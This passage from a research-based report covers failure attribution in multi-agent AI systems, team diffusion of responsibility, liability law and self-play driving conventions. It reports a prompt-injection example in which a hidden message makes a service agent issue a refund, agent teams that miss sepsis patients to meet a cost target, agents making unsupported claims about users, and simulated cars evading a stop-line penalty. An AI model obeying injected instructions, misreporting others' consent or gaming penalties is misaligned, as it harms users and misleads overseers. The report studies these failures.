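| EMFA | 74% / 67% | 33% / 50% |
| ReCast | – | 33% / 45% |

On the automated logs, directly asking a model for the faulty step was no better than guessing. EMFA works backward from the point where the failure became visible, tracing which earlier outputs fed into it and marking where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A language model then judges which of up to four candidate steps would have made the run succeed if corrected. ReCast instead uses a smaller trained network to score each step from the internal activations of a language model reading the log.

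Even the best methods miss the decisive step in half of the automated logs and two-thirds of the others. Their results are good enough to help an engineer decide where to look first, but would be weak evidence in a dispute between two companies.

Scores are much higher on another benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, which contains 12,326 failures that researchers planted by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. Jin and colleagues report 91 percent for ReCast after training it on other runs from the same benchmark. But a random guess was right 26 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna found the step in 64 percent of cases without special training. That is twice Luna's score on the automated Who&When logs, so planted errors seem to be easier to find than natural ones.

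There may be no single correct way to assign fault for a failed run. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) hired three experts to independently mark every faulty step in 289 failed runs. All three experts agreed on 16 percent of the steps that anyone marked, two agreed on 28 percent, and only one expert marked the remaining 56 percent. The experts had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

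This is the baseline problem again, and it suggests that some of the "errors" on Who&When are defensible answers. It doesn't excuse all of them, because a method can also disagree with every expert. Investigators agree much more when they share a set of categories. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports an agreement score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, among people who sorted failures on a software-engineering benchmark using a fixed list of causes. Sorting failures by type is easier than finding the step at fault, but the contrast fits the rest of the evidence on right of way, where people agree about fault once they agree about the rule.

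### Rerunning the failure with one change

To show that a step caused a failure, an investigator needs to know what would have happened if that step had been different, which a log doesn't record. With software agents, unlike crashed robotaxis, the investigator can sometimes find out by restoring the run to that step, changing it and rerunning everything after it.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to grant the refund, pays it and sends the customer a confirmation. The payment step only carried out the earlier decision, so blaming it would lead the developer to look in the wrong place.

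Replay is complicated by the fact that a language model can respond differently to the same input. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group bookings with nothing changed, and 45.5 percent of the Opus 5 runs succeeded. When they let only a lead agent check out, 47.4 percent succeeded. Without the unchanged reruns for comparison, using a lead agent would seem to have rescued almost half the failures, when it made practically no difference. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages did help, raising the success rate to 73.1 percent.

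Some tests for blame don't allow enough for luck. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. Suppose a run would succeed 20 percent of the time anyway, and an investigator tries five replacements for a harmless step. The probability that at least one succeeds by chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Comparing success rates over reruns is safer but takes many of them. If 3 of 10 reruns succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 60 percent. With 30 successes in 100, the range narrows to between 22 and 40 percent.

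Randomness also makes early steps appear to be at fault. Suppose the refund agent makes the wrong decision half the time, whatever came before. Rerunning from either the lookup or the decision gives a bad outcome in 50 percent of cases, because the agent makes the decision again. Rerunning from the payment gives a bad outcome in 100 percent of cases. The lookup therefore appears as important as the decision, although the lookup contained no error. To avoid this mistake, Shah picks the latest step at which a rerun still changes the result, which here is the decision. The method found the right step in small artificial cases with a known answer, but Shah did not test it on real failures. Where two steps cause harm only together, the method divides the blame between them using Shapley values.

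Shah's rule resembles the last clear chance doctrine, whereas Who&When looks for the earliest decisive error. In the case of the lost 40 lines, the earliest decisive error was arguably B's failure to mark the file at 10:00, and the last chance to save A's work was B's save at 10:20. Both rules therefore place the fault with B. On B's reading of the instruction, however, only A broke it, so the choice between these rules and one based on breaking the instruction decides who is at fault before anything is rerun.

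Replay has practical limits too. *DoVer* (2025) tests a theory of blame by intervening and rerunning, which requires checkpoints to restart from, and it reports that adding these to existing systems took considerable work. Nobody can rerun a real payment or an email already sent. If the agents belong to different companies, an investigator would also need each company to supply the model versions and private instructions it was using at the time.

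### When no agent owns the whole result

Teams can also fail without any conflict between users. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a project manager agent split the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder.

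The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients would raise the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

Teams sacrificed patients more often than single agents did. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave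 from tests of one agent or from the team's results on a different task.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix it once they knew. The table shows each arrangement's gain over the ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points averaged over the models. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after adjusting statistically for whether any agent tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

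| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team | Gain left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with group chat | 13 (could be chance) | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

Those three behaviors account for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the language model that labeled the behaviors had access to the outcome of each run. Its instructions did, however, require a quotation for every label. The explanation also fits the news task less well, since the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap there for only one of the five models.

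The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a document stating the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Neither having agents review each other's work nor telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety reliably closed the gap. In a separate test on consulting proposals, adding an independent ethics lead raised teams of an older model, Opus 4.1, above the single agent's ethics score. All these results come from Claude models, so other developers' agents may respond differently.

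It is hard to fault a coder that finished its own part and left the others alone. Developers are right to train agents to stay within their assignments, since an agent that freely edits other agents' files will cause collisions like the one between A and B. The fault more plausibly lies with whoever set up the team without assigning anyone to check the combined work. A safety lead also needs an exception to any rule about files in use, or its authority will cause new disputes.

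A lead helps when a team has nobody to set priorities. In the computing-budget scenarios, teams with a lead did better than teams without one at every size, and with four or eight users, a lead told to rank jobs by value did better than even the coordinator. A lead didn't help with the group bookings, where the problem was unread messages. When the agents belong to strangers, there may also be nobody with the authority to appoint a lead.

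### Who answers for which agent?

One company usually builds, owns and operates a robotaxi. The two coding agents may involve several separate parties, including A's user, B's user, the companies that developed their models and the platform that hosts the folder. Proposals for connecting an agent's conduct to someone who can pay draw on agency law, identifiers and logs, and the agent's design.

Agency law makes a person responsible for what a representative does within the authority that person has given. Applied to software, it would make each user responsible for their own agent, so anyone who suffers a loss would at least have someone to claim against. Mukherjee and Chang recount that Roman law made slaveholders fully liable for deals that an enslaved person made on their orders. For other deals connected with a fund the enslaved person managed, slaveholders were liable only up to the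 fund's value. A modern rule could similarly limit a user's liability to the budget they had given an agent, but victims would not be fully compensated when an agent with a small budget did a lot of damage.

Under agency law, it is hard to decide what a user authorized. Mukherjee and Chang imagine someone who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful, general instruction and had no practical way to supervise the copying, while the developer can argue that it sold a general-purpose tool. The lost file raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Whether A's user authorized the edit depends on what "in use" meant, so applying agency law still requires interpreting the disputed rule.

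Identifiers and logs help establish whose agent did what, a question that comes before fault. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses both. An identifier would link an agent to its user, developer or operator, as a license plate links a car to its owner. A log would record the agent's actions. In the folder example, the log would show that B's save at 10:20 started from a copy that was 20 minutes old, but not whether B was entitled to expect the file to stay the same.

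Logs should record agents' actions as well as the agents' own accounts of them. In the group bookings, Paliskara and colleagues found that at least one agent made an unsupported claim about a person in 58 percent of Opus 5 team runs and 53 percent of Sonnet 5 runs. An agent's message that another user agreed to a change is therefore poor evidence that the user did, and a record of the user's own approval would be much better.

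Mukherjee and Chang's own proposal, which treats an agent's goals, predictions and safeguards as evidence of its makers' fault, comes closest to identifying who was at fault. An investigator would ask whether B's developer had built it to check for changes before saving, and whether the platform could have refused an outdated copy. The case against the platform looks strongest, because one inexpensive check would have protected every user regardless of how their agents interpreted the rule. Similarly, a company that deployed a team of agents on a medical task without making any of them responsible for overall safety would now find it harder to argue that the gap was unforeseeable.

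These approaches work better together, since an investigator has to identify an agent before examining its design, and has to connect the design to someone who can pay. But negligence law may not apply to the two coding agents, because it rarely covers purely financial losses and 40 lost lines of code may not count as damaged property. The terms of service, which the platform wrote, would then probably decide who bears the loss.

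## Can agents learn to anticipate how others read the rules?

The two coding agents would have had no dispute if each had foreseen how the other would read "do not touch files in use." This foresight combines the abilities to predict what another agent will do, infer which norm it follows, and predict what it expects in return.

An agent can predict how others will behave without knowing any norms. If cars on the right at a certain crossing usually wait for whoever arrives first, software trained on recordings from that crossing will predict that the next car will wait too. The prediction may fail at another crossing or with another fleet. An agent that has inferred the norm can do better in new places, because a car that follows the statute at one unmarked crossing will probably follow it at the next. But even if agent A knows agent B's norm, B's choice may depend on what B expects A to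 do. In the Los Angeles crash, whoever was guiding the delivery robot presumably expected the Waymo to wait.

### Inferring a norm from what others do

Suppose A is on the left at the unmarked crossing and has to work out whether cars on the right follow the custom of first come, first served or the statute. A starts by assuming the two are equally likely. When A arrives first, a car on the right yields with probability 0.8 if it follows the custom and 0.3 if it follows the statute (these numbers are invented). A then observes three such cars, and all three yield.

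Three yields in a row have a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 under the custom and 0.3³ = 0.027 under the statute. By Bayes' rule, the probability that these cars follow the custom is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.027), or 0.95. The chance that the next car yields is lower, about 0.775, because it averages the yield rates under both readings (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3).

| Yields observed | Probability that the custom applies | Chance that the next car yields |
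|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.775 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.80 |

In the two-vehicle game, going is the better choice only if the other vehicle yields with a probability above 5/6 (about 0.83). A should therefore wait even after seeing three yields. More observations would not change that, because even if A were certain about the norm, one car in five would still go. If cars that follow the norm yielded 95 percent of the time, three yields would raise the probability that the next car yields to 0.93, and A could go.

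The calculation also treats the three yields as independent evidence. Three cars from one fleet run the same software, so their yields may provide little more evidence than one yield. A car may also yield for a reason unrelated to priority, such as a van blocking its view.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that made this kind of inference about many norms at once. In their simulated world, agents collected apples, which grew back more slowly as a nearby river got dirtier. The norms included prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory, and obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river once it was more than 30 percent dirty. A newcomer watched three experienced agents and updated the probability of each of 68 candidate norms. It treated conduct that went against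 an agent's own interest, such as leaving ripe apples alone, as evidence of a norm.

After 300 steps, the newcomer had learned, on average, 83 percent of the five norms that the others followed. Earlier trial-and-error methods had needed millions of steps. But only 32 percent of the norms the newcomer accepted were real. At those averages, a newcomer would accept about 13 norms, of which about four were real.

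Newcomers inferred some false norms from coincidences. Cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody moved about while it was more than 55 percent dirty, and newcomers concluded that a norm forbade it. They also tended to miss a real obligation, which required a farmer to chase a cleaner to pay them in apples, because farmers often failed to catch up. A robotaxi could make either mistake at a crossing. If it wrongly infers that it must wait, it mostly loses time, but if it wrongly infers that others must wait for it, it may cause a crash.

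Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents assume that everyone follows the same norms and knows them for certain, so no agent has to work out what the others believe. This assumption leaves out the main difficulty at the unmarked crossing, where two fleets each follow their own reading of the rules. Software could keep a separate estimate of each fleet's reading if it can recognize which fleet a car belongs to. It would still need a way to estimate what that fleet's cars expect it to do.

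The assumption does help agents create norms where none exist. Three newcomers with no experienced agents to watch converged on shared norms, although many served no purpose. That could be good enough for right of way, because the choice of convention is arbitrary.

Sanctions could speed up this learning. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not test them, but they argue that a punishment provides both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply. On the road, drivers usually sanction each other by honking. In *Normative active inference*, Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025) simulate a car that has to make way for an emergency vehicle. It can cross a solid line, and perhaps get honked at, or keep its lane until the line becomes dashed. Their model treats a legal rule as a hidden cause of other drivers' conduct, and the car's preferences change with the legal context it infers. This approach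 suits conflicts between two clear rules. At the unmarked crossing, a honk would be harder to interpret, because the driver might be objecting to A going or to A hesitating.

### Conventions that strangers do not share

Many developers now train driving software through *self-play*, in which an agent practices with copies of itself. The traffic around the agent improves as the agent does, and the developer needs few or no recordings of human driving. But the agent can settle on conventions that work only among its copies. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that such agents have no reason to prefer one side of the road to the other. The agents may also drive closer together than human reaction times allow, because they all react in exactly the same way.

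In the two-vehicle game, agents that coordinate perfectly in self-play can fail in every encounter with agents they didn't train with. Suppose company X's cars learn that the car on the right goes first, and company Y's learn that the car on the left does. Within each fleet every encounter succeeds, and the average payoff is 0.5. When an X car meets a Y car, both go if the X car is on the right, and both wait if it is on the left. If the two arrangements are equally common, the average payoff is −5.5. Agents that have no convention and use the best stable random strategy do better, averaging −5/6.

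Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found a convention of this sort. They trained cars on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy the software. In 63 tests, one car approached a junction on the main road while another approached on a side road with a yield line. The cars never collided, but in 59 percent of the tests the car on the main road let the other go first. When the researchers hid the yield lines from the software, the outcome changed in only one test.

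The cars had evidently learned to coordinate by some cue other than legal priority, which is not surprising because the training did not reward yielding at the line. But in more than half of those encounters, a human driver on the main road would expect the opposite of what the cars did. When the same software pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car run by a different program, both cars sometimes braked and then did nothing to resolve the standoff.

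### Tying self-play to human driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky's remedy was to penalize an agent for straying from human habits. They first trained a model to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. During self-play, the agent then minimized a mixture of two terms:

(1 − *λ*) × (ordinary self-play loss) + *λ* × *D*

*D* measures how far the agent's choices differ from the imitation model's in the same situation, and *λ* sets how much weight that difference gets. If the model picks action *a* with probability *h*(*a*) and the agent picks it with probability *g*(*a*), *D* is the sum of *h*(*a*) ln[*h*(*a*)/*g*(*a*)] over all actions. In an invented example, people yield at a crossing 90 percent of the time. An agent that does the same has a *D* of 0, one that yields half the time has a *D* of 0.37, and one that yields 10 percent of the time has a *D* of 1.76. The penalty therefore grows steeply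 as an agent gets closer to doing the opposite of what people do.

In 2024, using human data reduced the share of cases in which cars collided from 8.9 to 6.4 percent among their own copies and from 27.3 to 14.7 percent among recorded human traffic. The cars still collided more than twice as often among human traffic as among their copies.

A follow-up by Cornelisse, Vinitsky and others, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used far more simulated driving, about 60 years' worth. The table shows how often the trained car collided with recorded traffic. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

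| Human data used | All collisions | At fault | Not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

Three hours of data cut at-fault collisions by more than two-thirds. The share of at-fault collisions above 15 mph, where serious injuries become much more likely, fell from 23 to 2 percent. In the 200 hardest scenes, at-fault rates were still between 2.1 and 2.8 percent.

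With ten minutes of data (the second row), at-fault collisions fell by a third while total collisions rose by more than 40 percent, so a developer who tracked only at-fault collisions would have missed the increase. The total probably rose partly because recorded cars cannot brake, so they run into a car that drives more slowly than the original did. Human-like cars took 64 steps on average to finish a trip that the others finished in 38. Real drivers would avoid many of these collisions.

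Imitation without self-play has the reverse problem. A model trained on 52 days of human driving was at fault for a collision in only 1.6 percent of cases among recorded human drivers, but when copies of it controlled every car, they collided in 6.1 percent. *SPACeR* (2025) combines the two approaches by using a large model of human driving as a source of reward during self-play. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that maintaining such a model takes substantial resources, and that penalizing software for departing from recorded habits keeps it from discovering better ones. However, a better right-of-way habit helps little if other drivers don't share it.

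### Practicing with many kinds of driver

Another approach is to train agents with such varied partners that unfamiliar ones are no longer unusual. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) did this at Apple in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, using a simulator called GIGAFLOW. One neural network controlled up to 150 road users at a time, each with randomly chosen priorities. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. An agent could observe the positions and speeds of nearby road users but not their goals or driving style, so it had to cope with whatever they did.

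A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. The resulting software averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents and beat specialized programs on three benchmarks without any human data. On one benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers judged that in only five of these was it at fault and able to avoid the crash. They attributed the rest to other vehicles' behavior, such as swerving into the car, or to scenes that began with the car already in a collision, usually with a pedestrian.

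Other groups have struggled to match this. Sisask and colleagues followed a similar method with a network about a tenth the size and scored around 30 out of 100 on a test where GIGAFLOW scored 93. They lost points mostly because their cars broke rules or left the road. Their better model collided about as rarely as GIGAFLOW.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested more directly how drivers cope with unfamiliar drivers. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, places one car among several kinds of traffic in 1,000 difficult scenes with merges, blocked lanes and unprotected turns. The table compares a self-play driver with a rule-based planner, which assumes everyone else will keep a constant speed and picks the best of 15 candidate speeds for itself.

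| Surrounding traffic | Self-play: at-fault collisions / reached goal | Rule-based: at-fault collisions / reached goal |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play driver | 0.5% / 97% | 0.9% / 31% |
| Aggressive drivers | 0.9% / 96% | 0.6% / 35% |
| Normal drivers | 3.4% / 89% | 0.7% / 30% |
| Simple lane-followers | 4.0% / 80% | 1.7% / 25% |
| Model that imitates people | 4.6% / 82% | 1.0% / 31% |
| Cautious drivers | 5.9% / 76% | 1.0% / 17% |
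| Recorded people | 21.2% / 64% | 3.1% / 21% |

The self-play driver did almost as well among aggressive drivers as among copies of itself, probably because it drives assertively too. It did much worse in cautious traffic and worst among recorded people, although that last figure overstates the danger because recordings cannot react. Over 100 billion training steps, its collision rate among copies stayed near zero, while its rate among simple lane-followers stayed about ten times higher and never steadily improved. GIGAFLOW added variety but needed an enormous amount of practice.

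The rule-based planner rarely caused a crash, but it usually failed to reach its destination, partly because it cannot change lanes. Distelzweig and colleagues combined it with the self-play driver, which took over only when none of the planner's options was workable. Among cautious drivers, this cut the at-fault collision rate from 5.9 to 1.7 percent, and 67 percent of trips still succeeded. Among recorded human drivers, the collision rate was still 14.6 percent.

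All these tests vary driving style rather than how drivers read a rule. A driver trained among both timid and reckless cars may never have encountered a polite, competent one that reads the rule as giving it priority. Developers could easily add such cars by having some simulated cars follow the statute and others follow the local custom.

### Writing the priority rules in

Software can also look up who has priority instead of learning it. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a neural network drives in routine situations and a slower planner with explicit rules takes over when the network's path looks too risky. In simulated cases where another vehicle ran a red light, the combined system had 89 percent fewer collisions than the network alone. The simulator supplied some information that a real car would have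 to detect for itself.

Their rule for an unmarked crossing sets specific thresholds where Texas law is vague. A car must give way to a vehicle from the right that is due to enter within five seconds or is less than 10 meters away. A higher-ranking rule gives priority to a car that is already in the intersection. Suppose car A enters when car B, coming from its right, is six seconds away, and then crosses slowly. A has priority because it is already in the intersection. Under the same rules, B also has priority because A is not on its right. The planner would probably still brake, since it treats nearby vehicles as a risk whatever their priority. But two cars with identical rules can still get conflicting answers about who goes first, because each applies the rules from its own position.

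### Do language models judge priority as people do?

Some developers build driving software on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary language. If such a model judged right of way as local drivers do, a car could use it to anticipate them. In *Robusto-2*, Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues (2026) showed 20 short dashcam clips from Lima and New York to ten drivers from each city and to ten models. Each driver and model answered 20 questions per clip, including which vehicle had the right of way.

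Drivers from the two cities gave similar answers, but the models' answers differed from theirs. On rating questions, such as how hazardous a scene was, the gap was wider for the clips from Lima. In a further test, another language model scored how well pairs of answers agreed, from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. Agreement between people and models averaged 0.22, but fell to almost exactly zero when models related to the scorer were left out.

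The study offers only indirect evidence about right of way, because the researchers analyze that question together with four others. They also chose the clips on which models disagreed most, which makes the models look less reliable than they would on ordinary footage. The drivers were all students aged 18 to 30 answering in English, so they may have been more alike than the two cities' drivers in general. Still, a developer should not assume that a model's answer about who has priority matches what the driver across the junction thinks.

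### What should training penalize?

An agent learns to anticipate others only as far as its reward makes that worthwhile. Suppose B has priority under the statute, and its developer penalizes only at-fault crashes. In the two-vehicle game, let *p* be the chance that A goes. B now gets 1 if it goes and A yields, and 0 if they crash, because A takes the blame. Going is worth 1 − *p* and yielding is worth *p* − 1, so B should go however likely a crash is. If the reward counted the full crash loss of 10, B would yield whenever *p* was above 1/6. At *p* = 1/4, for example, going would be worth −1.75 and yielding −0.75.

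The blame-only reward also gives B no reason to brake once A has failed to yield. If the developer used a benchmark's fault test under which a stationary car is never at fault, B might learn to stop in another car's path.

The self-play studies did not use blame-only rewards, so the evidence for these effects is indirect. But agents do exploit gaps in how developers define a violation. Sisask and colleagues penalized their cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane.

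The results also show that one careless car makes a collision much more likely. Each simulated car had a randomly drawn penalty for collisions. Pairs that included a car with a very low penalty made up slightly less than a fifth of all pairs but about half of all collisions, and the other car's penalty made little difference. If one company trained its cars only to avoid blame, careful cars from other companies could not fully compensate.

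Training a car always to yield also avoids blame, but rivals who learned that a fleet always gives way would train their cars to go, and the yielding fleet would wait every time. Two yielding fleets would block each other. The rule-based planner in BehaviorBench shows a mild version of this, reaching its goal half as often among cautious drivers as among aggressive ones. Hesitation can also be dangerous. When Distelzweig and colleagues gave the test car different driving styles, the cautious version collided slightly more often than the normal one.

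A better reward would penalize every collision in full, regardless of fault, and add a smaller penalty for blocking others. It would resemble Shavell's liability rule, with the simulator in place of the state. It would not teach a car which norm to follow. Rewarding compliance directly is difficult, and Sisask and colleagues say they have yet to find a general way to determine whether a car yielded at a line.

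### Telling the other car

Communication can replace much of this inference. After A had watched three cars yield, the chance that the next would yield was 0.775, which was too low for A to go. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that cars can send a short message meaning "I am waiting," that 95 percent of cars about to yield send it, and that 10 percent of cars about to go send it by mistake. If A receives one such message, the chance that the sender will yield rises to 0.97, and A can safely go.

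A promise to wait is fairly trustworthy even between rivals, because a car gains nothing by breaking it. The other car, believing the promise, would go too, and they would crash. A claim to go first deserves less trust, since it benefits the car that makes it and both cars can make it at once. Companies would therefore do well to start with offers to yield and a rule for what happens when both cars offer. Messages would also leave a record, so if A had promised to wait and then went, an investigator would not need to decide between custom and statute.

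The Waymo and the delivery robot in Los Angeles could have avoided their collision if the robot had sent a message that it was still crossing. The driver who stopped for the Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas had no way to send such a message. Lights and gestures could reach such a driver if there were a shared convention for what they meant. Fleets in one building can negotiate through a shared schedule because someone required them all to connect to it, but nobody has done that for public roads. As long as some road users cannot exchange messages, cars will need to anticipate what strangers will do.

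### Should a car that can anticipate owe more care?

If software can reliably foresee that another driver may read the rule differently, there is a good case for expecting it to act on that. Abbott's later standard, which compares computers with each other, would treat better foresight the same way as faster braking.

The hard part is proving that an agent can anticipate how others read the rules. A company could truthfully report that its cars had almost no at-fault collisions in billions of simulated encounters, all against copies of themselves. BehaviorBench's self-play driver had such a record, but it was at fault about 12 times as often among unfamiliar, cautious drivers. A useful test would have to include other companies' software and cars that follow a different reading of the rule.

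Official benchmarks do not yet cover how well agents anticipate others' readings of the rules. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) describes United Nations guidelines that compare automated vehicles with a model of a "competent and careful" driver. The model handles cases such as a car cutting in or braking ahead, where everyone benefits from the same response. Suryana and colleagues asked 18 experts about a more ambiguous case, in which a car is stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with a double yellow line. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about obeying the line. Their advice is sensible but does not give a court a threshold for how much foresight to demand at a crossing.

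Courts could apply the reasonable-person test to developers by asking what competent ones can achieve. Holding each company to its own test results would also be a mistake, because a company that measured its cars' foresight would then face a stricter duty than one that never did, and would have reason to stop measuring.

A higher standard should also apply to both cars. If only the car that anticipates better had to give way, A's developer could neglect anticipation and rely on B to brake every time. B would bear the consequences of A's poor foresight, and A's developer would have less reason to improve its software as B's got better.
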